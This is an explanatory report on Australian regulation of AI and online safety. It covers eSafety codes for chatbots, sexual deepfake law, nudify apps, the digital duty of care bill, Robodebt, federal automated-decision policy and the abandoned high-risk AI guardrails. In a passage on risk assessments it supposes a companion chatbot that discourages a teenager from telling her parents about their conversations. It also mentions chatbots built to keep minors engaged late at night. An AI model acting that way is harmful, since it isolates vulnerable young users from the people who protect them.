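If industry bodies draft a code that the commissioner considers inadequate, the commissioner can write a binding standard instead. In June 2023 the commissioner declined to register a code for search engines because Google and Microsoft had just announced that they would add generative AI to theirs. The industry rewrote it within about three months. The main rules for AI services took effect on these dates:

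| In force from | Rule | AI services covered | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Search engine code | Search engines that generate answers | Limit child sexual abuse and terrorist material, including AI-generated material |
| 22 December 2024 | Standard for "designated internet services", a broad category of websites and apps | Higher-risk AI generators; sites that distribute AI models | Reduce the risk that people use them to make such material |
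| 9 March 2026 | Codes on age-restricted material | Companion chatbots and general assistants, among others | Keep pornography, extreme violence and material promoting self-harm or eating disorders from under-18s |

The March 2026 rules depend on how likely a service is to produce the restricted material. A companion app that offers sexual role-play must check that its users are adults, and asking them to tick a box saying they are 18 is not enough. A general assistant can rely more on filters that stop it from producing such material. The maximum penalty was A$49.5 million when these codes began.

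The codes mostly regulate types of content, so a companion chatbot that kept a 14-year-old talking until 3 a.m. every night would probably comply with them if it didn't mention sex, violence or self-harm.

### The offence of sharing sexual deepfakes

Since September 2024 it has been a federal crime to share sexual material of an adult online without that person's consent, whether the material is real or fake. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the person did not consent or was reckless about whether they did. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the accused also made the fake. Exceptions cover uses such as law enforcement and medicine. Older laws on child abuse material, which carry heavier penalties, apply to images of children.

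The federal offence of sharing sexual deepfakes does not cover someone who makes one and keeps it private, although Victoria and New South Wales have made creating one a state crime. It applies to the person who sends the image, so it gives police little help against a company that sells the software. It also does not cover fake videos that are not sexual, such as one of a politician taking a bribe or a banker promoting a scam. Some private members' bills would give people wider rights over their likeness.

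The commissioner can also sue under the civil rules. Anthony Rotondo posted fake sexual images of prominent Australian women on a website and refused to take them down, saying a removal notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500, nearly two years after the commissioner began the case.

### Apps that generate nude images

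The regulator took one of its most effective actions against "nudify" apps without going to court. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose three nudify services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. People had used them to make fake nude images of school students. The warning relied on the December 2024 standard because the company had failed to stop its services from producing child sexual abuse material. In November the company blocked Australian users.

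That was a quick result against a foreign company, but users can get around a geographic block, and the company paid no penalty. The case also depended on images of children, so a service that reliably rejected children's photographs and digitally undressed only adults would have been harder to pursue under the same standard.

Under the exposure draft of the duty of care bill, released in September 2026, the commissioner could act against an app or website designed or used mainly to generate fake nudes. The commissioner would send a notice to app stores and search engines, giving them 24 hours to remove the app, links to it or advertising for it. These companies are much easier to reach than an anonymous developer. But someone who already had the web address could still use the site, and the "mainly" test would exclude a general image generator if fake nudes were a small part of its traffic.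 The bill Parliament passed gives the commissioner power to remove nudify apps.

The draft would also speed up removal notices by cutting the 48-hour wait to 24 hours and letting the commissioner waive it if a service has no working complaints system. If someone reposts bullying or abusive material within six months, even if the material has been cropped or its text changed, the victim would not have to complain to the service again.

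### Who owes the digital duty of care

An independent review of the Online Safety Act found that the Act had not kept pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* records that the reviewer argued for a shift from removing material after the event to preventing harm through the design of services. The online safety bill passed the Senate 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

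Under the draft, the duty falls on whoever provides an online service or can control it day to day. The draft lists social media, messaging, websites, search engines and app stores, and adds services that let users generate material with AI and share it through one of these other services. A chatbot that doesn't let users share what they generate would probably still be covered as a website or app. This matches the government's description of the final law, which includes AI chatbots.

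The duty therefore attaches to the service. OpenAI would owe it for ChatGPT, which it develops and runs. If a small company built a companion app on OpenAI's model, that company would owe the duty for the app, and OpenAI might not, because it would not run the app. Separate safety duties proposed for frontier AI companies would cover the models themselves.

The bill's central wording changed between September and November. The draft required a service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test that Australian courts have applied for decades in workplace safety cases. Information Age quotes the later bill as requiring services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined whether the standard was clear enough. Until courts interpret the new wording, companies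 will have less precedent to rely on than under the draft.

### Risk assessments and design

In the draft, a safe environment for adults means protection from "seriously harmful" material and conduct, including child sexual abuse, encouragement of suicide, and instructions for committing crimes. An assistant that explained to an adult how to break into a neighbour's email account could therefore raise an issue under the duty. The protection for children is wider, covering pornography, content that encourages eating disorders, bullying, and harm from the way a service is designed.

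A provider would have to assess these risks in writing at least once a year, and again before any change that could create new ones. In the assessment, the provider would identify the foreseeable risks, who they might harm and which features cause them. It would also record what it is doing about each risk, how well it expects this to work, and why. The provider would have to keep each assessment for six years and give it to the commissioner within 30 days of a request.

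Suppose the company behind a companion app with 40,000 Australian users plans to switch to a new language model that remembers past conversations. It would first have to consider whether this memory might draw a distressed teenager into longer and more secretive conversations. It might test the model with 200 scripted conversations, find that in 12 of them the model discourages the teenager from telling her parents, and delay the launch until it had fixed the problem. Under the complaints system, the regulator might have learned of the fault only after a family reported it, if at all.

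The draft's detailed design rules fit social media better than chatbots. Social media services would have to turn off certain features for under-16s, such as endless feeds, like counts and disappearing posts. A companion chatbot keeps people engaged in other ways, such as saying that it missed them. Those methods would still count in its risk assessment, and the minister could add features to the list, but the ban applies only to social media. The minister could also require services to give users more control over their features. According to So, the final bill requires platforms to let users turn off algorithms.

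The draft also provides for approved researchers, who could get data from services, and for fake "sock puppet" accounts. A researcher could use one to pose as a 14-year-old and record how a chatbot responds. Someone outside the company could then find a fault without waiting for a victim to notice it, which is hardly possible with the hiring tools discussed earlier.

### Penalties, lawsuits and start dates

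The commissioner could warn a company, direct it to fix a problem or seek a civil penalty. ABC News gives the maximum penalty as 5% of global revenue, but Information Age gives it as A$109 million or up to 5%. The difference matters for AI companies because 5% exceeds A$109 million only when global revenue is above about A$2.2 billion. If the limit is 5% alone, a chatbot start-up with A$20 million in revenue would face a maximum penalty of A$1 million.

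Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University whom So quotes, thinks the new right to sue may change large companies' behaviour more than regulators' fines do. Reports differ on whom people can sue. Information Age says the right extends to harm from AI and other digital services, while So refers to social media companies. If the right covers AI, a family harmed by a chatbot might avoid the dispute in consumer law over whether a chatbot counts as "goods", but would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

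The draft's new notice powers, including those against nudify apps, would start the day after royal assent. The duty would start a year later, when the codes and standards would end. If the act keeps that timetable, the March 2026 chatbot rules will stay in force until late 2027. After that, much will depend on how the commissioner uses the power to set binding requirements for risk assessments, because the draft has no rule on companion chatbots as specific as the one it would repeal.

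### Breadth, free expression and age checks

Opponents argue that the law is too vague and will lead companies to censor lawful speech. Senator Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, objected to "undefined concepts of harm". The Liberal Party said in *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill* (2026) that the draft gave the communications minister too much power. The American ambassador, David Brat, said the law would burden American companies more than their competitors. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. That promise may discourage some companies from spending heavily to comply.

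Henderson's criticism is partly right. The draft lists many kinds of harmful material in some detail, but it does not define "harm", and it includes anything that "could inflict serious harm to a child". The minister could also add to the lists without a new act, although either house of Parliament can usually veto such additions. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide or drug use at all, even with a nurse or a worried parent. The Senate committee considered how the bill should treat public health and harm reduction material, and the version it examined excluded some material from the duty.

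The Australian Government's main reply, set out in *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), is that the duty concerns how services work and that the commissioner will not rule on individual posts outside the existing complaint schemes. The draft also exempts lawful private communication between consenting adults. That exemption would not clearly protect an adult's private conversation with a chatbot, because only one party is an adult.

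One clause listed content that encourages "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children. Critics feared it would restrict ordinary criticism of feminism. According to So, the bill's definitions on this subject changed, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the law was not about disagreeing with feminism or expressing an opinion. Wells also said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website.

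Age checks create a conflict between child safety and privacy. A service needs some idea of a user's age to treat a 15-year-old differently from an adult, and checking usually means collecting identity documents, scanning faces or analysing what users write. According to Biometric Update's *Age checks for social media not ready says Australian parliamentary committee*, a Senate committee had "deep reservations" in 2025 about making people give sensitive data to search engines and social media companies. The committee recommended delaying the ban on social media accounts for under-16s until June 2026, but the ban began on 10 December 2025 as planned.

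In response, the draft makes privacy one of the factors in deciding what a service must do. According to So, the final bill improved privacy safeguards. That may be enough for a search engine that blurs explicit images for everyone by default, but it is less reassuring for companion chatbots, whose users often tell them things they would not tell anyone else. An identity check could link those conversations to a real name, and a data breach could expose both.

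UTS (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the duty is too narrow. Because the duty focuses on harmful content and conduct, UTS doubts it would cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, which the European Union's Digital Services Act addresses. An AI-generated video that falsely shows a candidate withdrawing the night before an election could therefore fall outside both the duty and the sexual deepfake offence.

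## Automated decisions inside government

Federal agencies also use computer programs to help decide who gets a welfare payment, a visa or home care, and the people affected cannot go to another agency instead. Administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers, applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Robodebt, a federal scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, broke that law from July 2015 to November 2019.

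### How Robodebt produced false debts

Unemployment and student payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the Tax Office and asked them to explain any difference. If they could not, the department's program averaged the annual figure across the year and treated the result as their real fortnightly income.

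Suppose a woman has no work from July to December and receives A$500 a fortnight. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, so by the end of June she has earned A$26,000. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and applies the average of A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. If the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the program calculates that she was entitled to only A$75 a fortnight. It therefore bills her for A$425 a fortnight over 13 fortnights, a false debt of A$5,525.

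This example uses invented figures and a simplified payment rule, but the error was real. Averaging works for someone with a steady income, but many people on welfare have casual or seasonal work. They could disprove a debt with old payslips, though APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

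Robodebt used a calculation simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. It did not use machine learning or make predictions. It did so much damage because the department applied an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people and left them to prove the results wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an independent inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. Holmes concluded that it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews of people's income before 2017 and nearly 930,000 afterwards.

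Some people successfully challenged their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme continued. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, and that in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero.

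Holmes made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. The first was that the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which people could seek review of decisions, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The second was that it should consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems for technical faults, bias and ease of use.

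### Authority, reasons and review

An agency needs legal authority to let a computer program make a decision that legislation assigns to an official. Since 2001, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act has allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 such provisions across federal legislation. The OAIC's later *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found them in 64 statutes. Only some of these provisions include safeguards.

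Section 6A could not make Robodebt lawful, because it lets a program make only those decisions that an official could make. No official could lawfully treat a yearly average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

Decisions that require judgement are harder to automate. A program can easily check whether an applicant is over 18, but deciding whether a payment serves a "charitable purpose" may require someone to weigh the facts of the case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that Senate committees will look for provisions that let a program apply fixed criteria where an official should consider each case on its merits.

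It is also unclear whether some automated outputs count as decisions in law. Courts have generally limited the term to a final or operative step, so a program's recommendation may not qualify, even if an official approves it with little thought. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. Two of three Federal Court judges held that the Tax Office had not decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. Legislation can avoid this problem for the decisions it covers by treating a program's output as an official's decision.

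For many federal decisions, the people affected can ask for written reasons. When an agency uses a program with fixed rules, it should be able to say which rule the program applied to which facts. The Attorney-General's Department acknowledges that even programmers may be unable to explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular result. An official who adopts such a result would struggle to give reasons that the applicant could test.

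The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they use in decisions that affect the public, even before anyone asks for reasons. An agency must not disadvantage a person under an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. Suppose a grants program has an unpublished rule that treats a blank income field as a refusal to answer and rejects the application. An applicant who would have typed "0" had she known the rule could rely on this protection.

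She could also seek review. The Administrative Review Tribunal can reconsider the facts and substitute a new decision, whereas a court mainly checks whether the original decision was lawful. Either can correct an individual error, but only if someone applies, and people who trust an official letter or cannot face an appeal may pay instead.

Another weakness is that a person can be present throughout an assessment and still have no power over its result. This happened recently in aged care, where for most of a year a tool determined how much home support older people received and staff could not override it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports complaints that the tool cut people's support even as their condition declined. According to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the government changed course after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation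 and a revolt in the Senate, but staff can now correct only results that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney, an independent MP, was promoting a bill on the subject, and the complaints do not show how often the tool was wrong.

### The federal policy on AI in government

No federal statute deals specifically with how agencies use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) instead issues a policy that departments and many other agencies must follow. Its current version took effect on 15 December 2025, and DTA's *Strategy and oversight* and DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* set out these main duties:

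| Duty | What an agency must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency statement | Publish how it uses and manages AI; update the statement at least yearly | Already in force |
| Accountable official | Put one or more officials in charge of carrying out the policy | Already in force |
| Strategic position | Decide how to approach AI and tell staff | 15 June 2026 |
| Use-case owners and register | Name someone responsible for each AI use the policy covers; list these uses in an internal register | 15 December 2026 |
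| Impact assessment for new uses | Start assessing risks during design and finish before launch | 15 December 2026 |
| Review of existing uses | Check which are covered and apply the policy to them | 30 April 2027 |

Most of the duties that apply to individual systems were therefore not yet compulsory on 6 December 2026. Agencies will have to send their registers to the DTA every six months, but the policy does not require them to publish the registers.

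A department might want a machine-learning model to rank visa applications by fraud risk. If its assessment finds a high inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards), the department must report the project to its accountable official and put a board or senior executive in charge. Once it decides to go ahead, it must notify the DTA and review the system at least every 12 months. It does not need the DTA's approval. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* says the notice is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case".

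The policy also has large gaps in coverage. According to DTA's *Implementation*, the policy binds agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, only encourages separate government corporations to comply, and exempts defence and the intelligence agencies. The agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) is among those only encouraged to comply. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported that in early 2025 this agency was seeking technology to predict how much support disabled people need.

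Robodebt would probably fall outside the policy. The DTA uses an international definition of AI that covers systems which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A program that divides annual income by 26 does not do this, so an agency could comply fully with the AI policy and still run a similar scheme.

The policy sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) says courts are unlikely to enforce it, because they have been reluctant to grant remedies for breaches of policy rather than legislation. The DTA can still ask an accountable official for information, and an agency may want to avoid embarrassment in parliament or the press. By contrast, the privacy rule on automated decisions that starts on 10 December is legislation and binds most federal agencies, as well as larger companies.

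### What agencies have published

Almost 40% of the agencies bound by the transparency duty missed the February 2025 deadline, according to *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline*. From August that year, Weatherall and colleagues searched for transparency statements as an interested member of the public might, then checked agencies' websites one by one. They collected 110 statements but found none for 30 other bodies that the policy might cover. Johnson (2026) noted in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* that the DTA considers some of those bodies outside the policy's scope.

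The DTA's own records were not a reliable check on compliance. The DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 entities that it considered bound by the policy, and the researchers understood that it regarded all 92 as compliant. The list included a health agency that had ceased operations in 2014.

Publication has since improved. *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, an online tracker from the ANU School of Cybernetics, copies the statements daily. It lists 112 of 126 agencies as having published, 11 as exempt and three as still to publish. The DTA now keeps a central list of links to the statements, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended.

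The content of the statements is a more serious problem. The Treasury's statement rules out uses in which people deal directly with AI, or feel significant effects from it, "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them significantly but an official checks the result. Weatherall and colleagues found similar wording in 19 statements and blamed the DTA's standard, which combines these separate matters in one requirement. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies using AI.

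Other agencies did better. IP Australia, for example, disclosed that the public deals directly with a fully automated tool for checking trade marks. But *APS AI Tracker* (Swift 2025) reports that many agencies have copied the DTA's model statement almost word for word. These researchers read the agencies' statements but did not examine the systems themselves, so even a detailed statement might be wrong.

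The OAIC looked at automated decisions more broadly, including those made without AI. In October 2025 it reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they automate decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*: the Tax Office, Services Australia (which pays welfare benefits), and the veterans' and health departments. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

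The other 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with the authority to automate decisions does not necessarily use it. The OAIC found outside evidence that two of them probably were using automation, but it did not ask any agency directly. It plans to list automated decision-making explicitly in its guidelines on what agencies must publish. The Department of Education responded that any change should be well targeted and that the extra administrative work should be proportionate.

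In March 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which scrutinises public spending and administration, asked the government to set up a working group on AI. Its *List of recommendations* says the group should consider AI legislation, mandatory rules for the public service, and who should enforce them. The committee also wanted the annual staff census to ask public servants which AI tools they use, for which decisions, and with what training. The answers could reveal uses that an agency's managers do not know about, though staff might not admit to using an unapproved tool.

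The committee's boldest proposal was a permanent parliamentary committee whose approval the government would need to change AI rules in the public service. The joint select committee that Parliament appointed in August 2026 could only advise. An approval power would give Parliament real control, but it could also delay correcting a bad rule.

### The planned framework for automated decisions

In November 2023 the government accepted both of Holmes's recommendations on automation. Holmes had asked it only to "consider" a legal framework and an audit body, so accepting the recommendations did not commit it to either, but elsewhere in its response it committed to developing the framework. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework between November 2024 and January 2025 and received 41 submissions. In July 2026 Rowland and colleagues again listed the framework among the government's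 priorities but gave no date for a bill. Existing provisions such as section 6A continue to apply in the meantime.

The department has not decided which uses of automation the framework would cover. If it covered only final decisions, an agency might avoid the safeguards by having an official approve whatever the program recommends. If it covered every administrative action, agencies would have to do paperwork for routine tasks that hardly affect anyone. The department raised the possibility of applying the full safeguards to any automated step that has a large effect on the final decision. That seems the better test, because it would cover an aged care score that staff feel bound to accept but not a program that only retrieves a file.

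Publishing the rules inside a program is more contentious. Outside experts could compare them with the legislation, but the department warned that fraudsters could use them to design false claims and that some rules contain suppliers' trade secrets. It suggested that agencies might publish general principles or case studies instead. One sentence explaining that Robodebt divided annual income by 26 would have revealed the error, but a case study of someone with a steady salary would have hidden it. Publicity alone would not have stopped the scheme, which had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years.

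Another option would let a program approve claims but require it to send possible refusals to an official. The department objects that where the law leaves no discretion, the official would reach the same result more slowly. This is true when the program applies the law correctly and uses the right facts. The woman with the false A$5,525 debt needed someone who would notice the program's error and had the power to cancel the debt. The department is also considering a general power for officials to replace a program's decision with their own.

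Checks before launch and regular audits would put less of the burden on the people affected. An agency might have to assess a system's legal risks, test it, and update it when legislation changes. The department has deferred deciding who would audit these systems until it has designed the framework. The auditor would need strong powers to obtain documents, because several oversight bodies inquired into Robodebt while it was running and did not stop it.

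Respondents to the consultation broadly supported transparency, human intervention and review rights, with exemptions only in exceptional circumstances such as national security. In a survey reported in the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), 90% of respondents rated the right to ask for a review as very important, and half wanted stricter rules for automated systems than for human decision-makers. Only 20 people answered the survey, so it is weak evidence of public opinion.

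Western Australia already has such a law, the Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024, which the OAIC describes. If a state agency automates a significant decision about a Perth resident, she can ask for an explanation or for a human to intervene, but the act does not bind the federal agency that assesses her for aged care.

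## The 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, and why it was dropped

In September 2024 the federal government proposed ten requirements, called mandatory guardrails, for anyone who developed or deployed high-risk AI, including companies and public agencies in all the fields described so far. They would have had to meet several of these requirements before a system went into use. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the proposal for public comment in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The proposal never became a bill, and in December 2025 the government adopted a national AI plan that left the guardrails out.

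The department started from the view that existing regulation was "not fit for purpose" to address the distinct risks of AI, because few laws covered developers or applied before harm occurred, and harm was hard to prove.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the proposal, an AI system could count as high-risk because of what people used it for. A general-purpose model could also count as high-risk because its capabilities were too broad for anyone to foresee every use.

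To classify a system by its use, an organisation would have considered the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights, under Australian law or Australia's international obligations, where the interference was not justified
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant, such as access to housing or finance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
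- the wider economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The next step would have been to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. The department gave no formula for weighing these factors and set no score at which a system would become high-risk. It proposed to treat defence and national security uses separately.

The organisation would have made this assessment itself, and could have taken into account how well its own safeguards worked. A developer confident in its safeguards could therefore have decided that its system was not high-risk, and so avoided the duty to test whether those safeguards worked.

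The European Union and Canada had chosen to list high-risk uses rather than define them by principles. A list is easier to apply, but it can catch harmless tools in a listed field and miss dangerous ones in a field nobody thought of. The department leaned towards principles but asked the public which approach they preferred and whether some uses should be banned.

### A triage tool, a spam filter and a chatbot

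A hospital might use software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. If the software ranks a man with a heart attack too low, he could die, so the tool is high-risk on health grounds alone. It could also work less well for some groups. The department described an AI-driven device that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so they received too little treatment. The principles work well for this case, although the tool would probably also be a medical device that the TGA already regulates.

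An ordinary spam filter is low-risk because the user can usually find a wrongly filtered message in a junk folder. But if a housing agency set the same filter to delete messages permanently, and it deleted applications for emergency accommodation, the agency's use might well be high-risk. The department made a similar distinction for facial recognition, which need not be high-risk when it unlocks someone's own phone but could be when it determines access to an essential service.

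A general chatbot has no single use to assess, since the same product might write a birthday poem and advise someone about chest pain. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which it defined as models that people can use or adapt "for a variety of purposes". It reasoned that by the time anyone could foresee a particular harm, it might be too late to prevent it.

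That definition is broad enough to include a small language model that a student runs on a laptop, although the department elsewhere described this category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models. The department asked whether a threshold based on the computing power used in training, such as 10^25 or 10^26 calculations, would be better. The Reserve Bank of Australia raised concerns about the definitions of high-risk and general-purpose AI in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. The proposal was also unclear about what a florist would have to do when using the chatbot to write advertisements, which is a harmless use of a model that would have been classed as high-risk.

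### What each guardrail required

The guardrails would have divided duties between the organisations that build AI systems and those that use them, according to which could control each risk. An organisation that did both would have had both sets of duties.

| Guardrail | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible, how it will comply and how it trains staff | Publish who oversees the system in use |
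| 2. Risk management | Find and reduce risks, including flaws in a general-purpose model itself | Follow the developer's instructions; manage the risks of its own use |
| 3. Data | Check the quality and record the source of training and test data; keep it secure | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing | Test performance before release; probe general-purpose models for dangerous abilities | Monitor the system for new risks |
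| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Telling people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell people when AI helps decide about them or talks to them; try to label AI content |
| 7. Challenges | No separate duty | Set up a way for affected people to complain |
| 8. Supply chain | Tell deployers what the system can do, its limits and its risks | Tell the developer about incidents and new risks |
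| 9. Records | Document the design, data, training and tests | Document how it uses the system |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show before deployment that the system complies | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or major changes |

Organisations training large models with potentially dangerous abilities would also have had to tell the government about those training runs. No other Australian rule described so far gives the government notice of a model while a company is still building it.

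The department called software that judges job applicants' CVs high-risk. A retailer's tool ranked the 58-year-old applicant 90th. Under the guardrails, the developer would have had to test the tool before selling it, and a competent test would have compared older and younger applicants. The retailer would have had to tell her that it used AI and give her a way to complain. Regulators could have asked for the test results. She would still have had to rely on discrimination law for compensation, but she would have had a reason to suspect that something was wrong.

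How well the guardrails worked would have depended heavily on the conformity assessment. The department left open whether the developer, an independent assessor or a government body would carry it out. If developers could certify their own hiring tools, a careless one might assess its tool poorly, and nobody outside the company would notice until someone complained. Independent assessment would be more reliable but more expensive, and the department acknowledged that there might not be enough qualified assessors at first.

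### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The least disruptive option was to add the guardrails to existing laws one by one. ASIC might enforce them against lenders and the TGA against makers of medical software. Businesses would deal with regulators they already knew, and each regulator could adapt the rules to its field. But Parliament might have to amend many acts, some regulators might give the work a low priority, and the guardrails would not cover uses of AI that no regulator supervised.

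Another option was a framework law, which would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once for the whole economy. The definitions would have no force until Parliament amended another act to refer to them. For example, Parliament could amend the Age Discrimination Act to require employers to meet the testing guardrail. The definitions would be consistent, but existing regulators would enforce the guardrails with their current powers, which often do not extend to developers.

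The broadest option was a single AI act with its own penalties and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with more powers. Only this option would clearly have covered every developer. To limit duplication, existing laws could take precedence where they were at least as strict, so a medical device that met the TGA's rules might not have to meet the guardrails as well.

The department did not choose between the options. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia called the paper thoughtfully prepared.

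### From the Senate inquiry to the National AI Plan

The Senate had set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. In the committee's final report that November, the majority made 13 recommendations and backed the single AI act. It wanted the act to define high-risk AI by principles, with a list of examples that regulators could add to. The list would expressly include general-purpose models such as large language models, and the definition would cover uses of AI that affect people's rights at work. Other recommendations dealt with copyright, automated decisions and data centres.

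The committee's Coalition members, in opposition then as now, dissented. They wanted any AI policy to protect national security and democratic institutions without giving up the technology's benefits for jobs and productivity. In its response, the Australian Government (2026) pointed out that they had commented on all 13 recommendations but proposed no alternatives.

Political support for an AI act weakened during 2025. Ed Husic, the industry minister who had launched the guardrails proposal, lost his place in the ministry after the May election, and Tim Ayres took over. In August the Productivity Commission recommended in its interim report that the government pause the guardrails, as Startup Daily reported. The Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, disagreed. In September it called for a "proactive regulatory response" and warned that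 Australia could otherwise miss many of AI's benefits.

The government's National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, aimed to capture AI's economic opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. On safety, the government kept existing law as the foundation and asked regulators to report any gaps to the new AI Safety Institute. The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

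The government did not respond to the Senate committee until 1 April 2026. It grouped the recommendations by theme without saying which it accepted, so it did not directly answer the call for an AI act. It repeated that existing law is the foundation of its approach and listed work on privacy, online safety and medical software. The list does not include a guardrails framework, although some blogs describe a draft from January 2026.

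Neither the plan's safety chapter nor the response explains why the gaps the department identified in 2024 no longer called for the guardrails. The timing suggests that the Productivity Commission's interim report had some influence. The Commission released its final report on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. That was more than two weeks after the plan, so the final report cannot have caused the decision, but it contains the most detailed public case against the guardrails.

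### The Productivity Commission's case and its critics

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) described the guardrails as reasonable risk management and especially valuable as voluntary guidance for small businesses, but opposed making them compulsory across the economy. It recommended AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, where governments could not adapt existing laws and where technology-neutral rules were not feasible or would not work well enough.

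The Commission argues that few AI risks are entirely new. Employers discriminated before they had hiring software, and fraudsters impersonated people before they could clone voices. The law already prohibits both, so the Commission thinks governments should concentrate on whatever extra risk AI adds.

Critics reply that a prohibition is of little use if nobody can detect a breach. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a submission named after the department's paper, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that Australia's laws and enforcement systems were not fit for purpose. The research centre ADM+S told the Commission that the opacity of AI systems and their supply chains makes existing law "extremely difficult" to apply. The rejected job applicant is a good example. The critics' argument is weaker in consumer law, as the Trivago case showed.

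The Commission argues that governments should look for gaps in existing law before they write general AI rules. In a "gap analysis", each regulator would check how people use AI in its field, what extra risk this creates and whether current law covers that risk. Otherwise, a new act might repeat existing duties. The Commission praises the TGA's review of the medical device rules as a model.

The Human Technology Institute wanted a quick, high-level gap analysis done alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission answered that guardrails designed at the same time as the reviews could not reflect their findings. That is a good reason to wait before settling the final wording of an act, but it does not show why drafting could not begin. Reviews can also take a long time and still miss the hardest questions. The Treasury spent a year reviewing consumer law without studying the burden of proof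 in detail, and many of the TGA's findings called for more review. The Commission wanted the remaining reviews done urgently but set no deadline.

The Commission also said that the proposal "ignored the role of existing regulation". This seems too strong, because the department had suggested letting existing laws take precedence where they were strict enough, and comparing laws to minimise duplication. A better criticism is that the department had not done that comparison.

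The Commission also starts from the premise that rules should be technology-neutral. A ban on discrimination applies whether the bias comes from a manager, a spreadsheet or a language model, while an AI act would cover only the language model. Robodebt supports this view, because its program would probably not have counted as AI under the department's definition. The Commission cites the 2024 sexual deepfake offence, which covers sharing both real and fake images.

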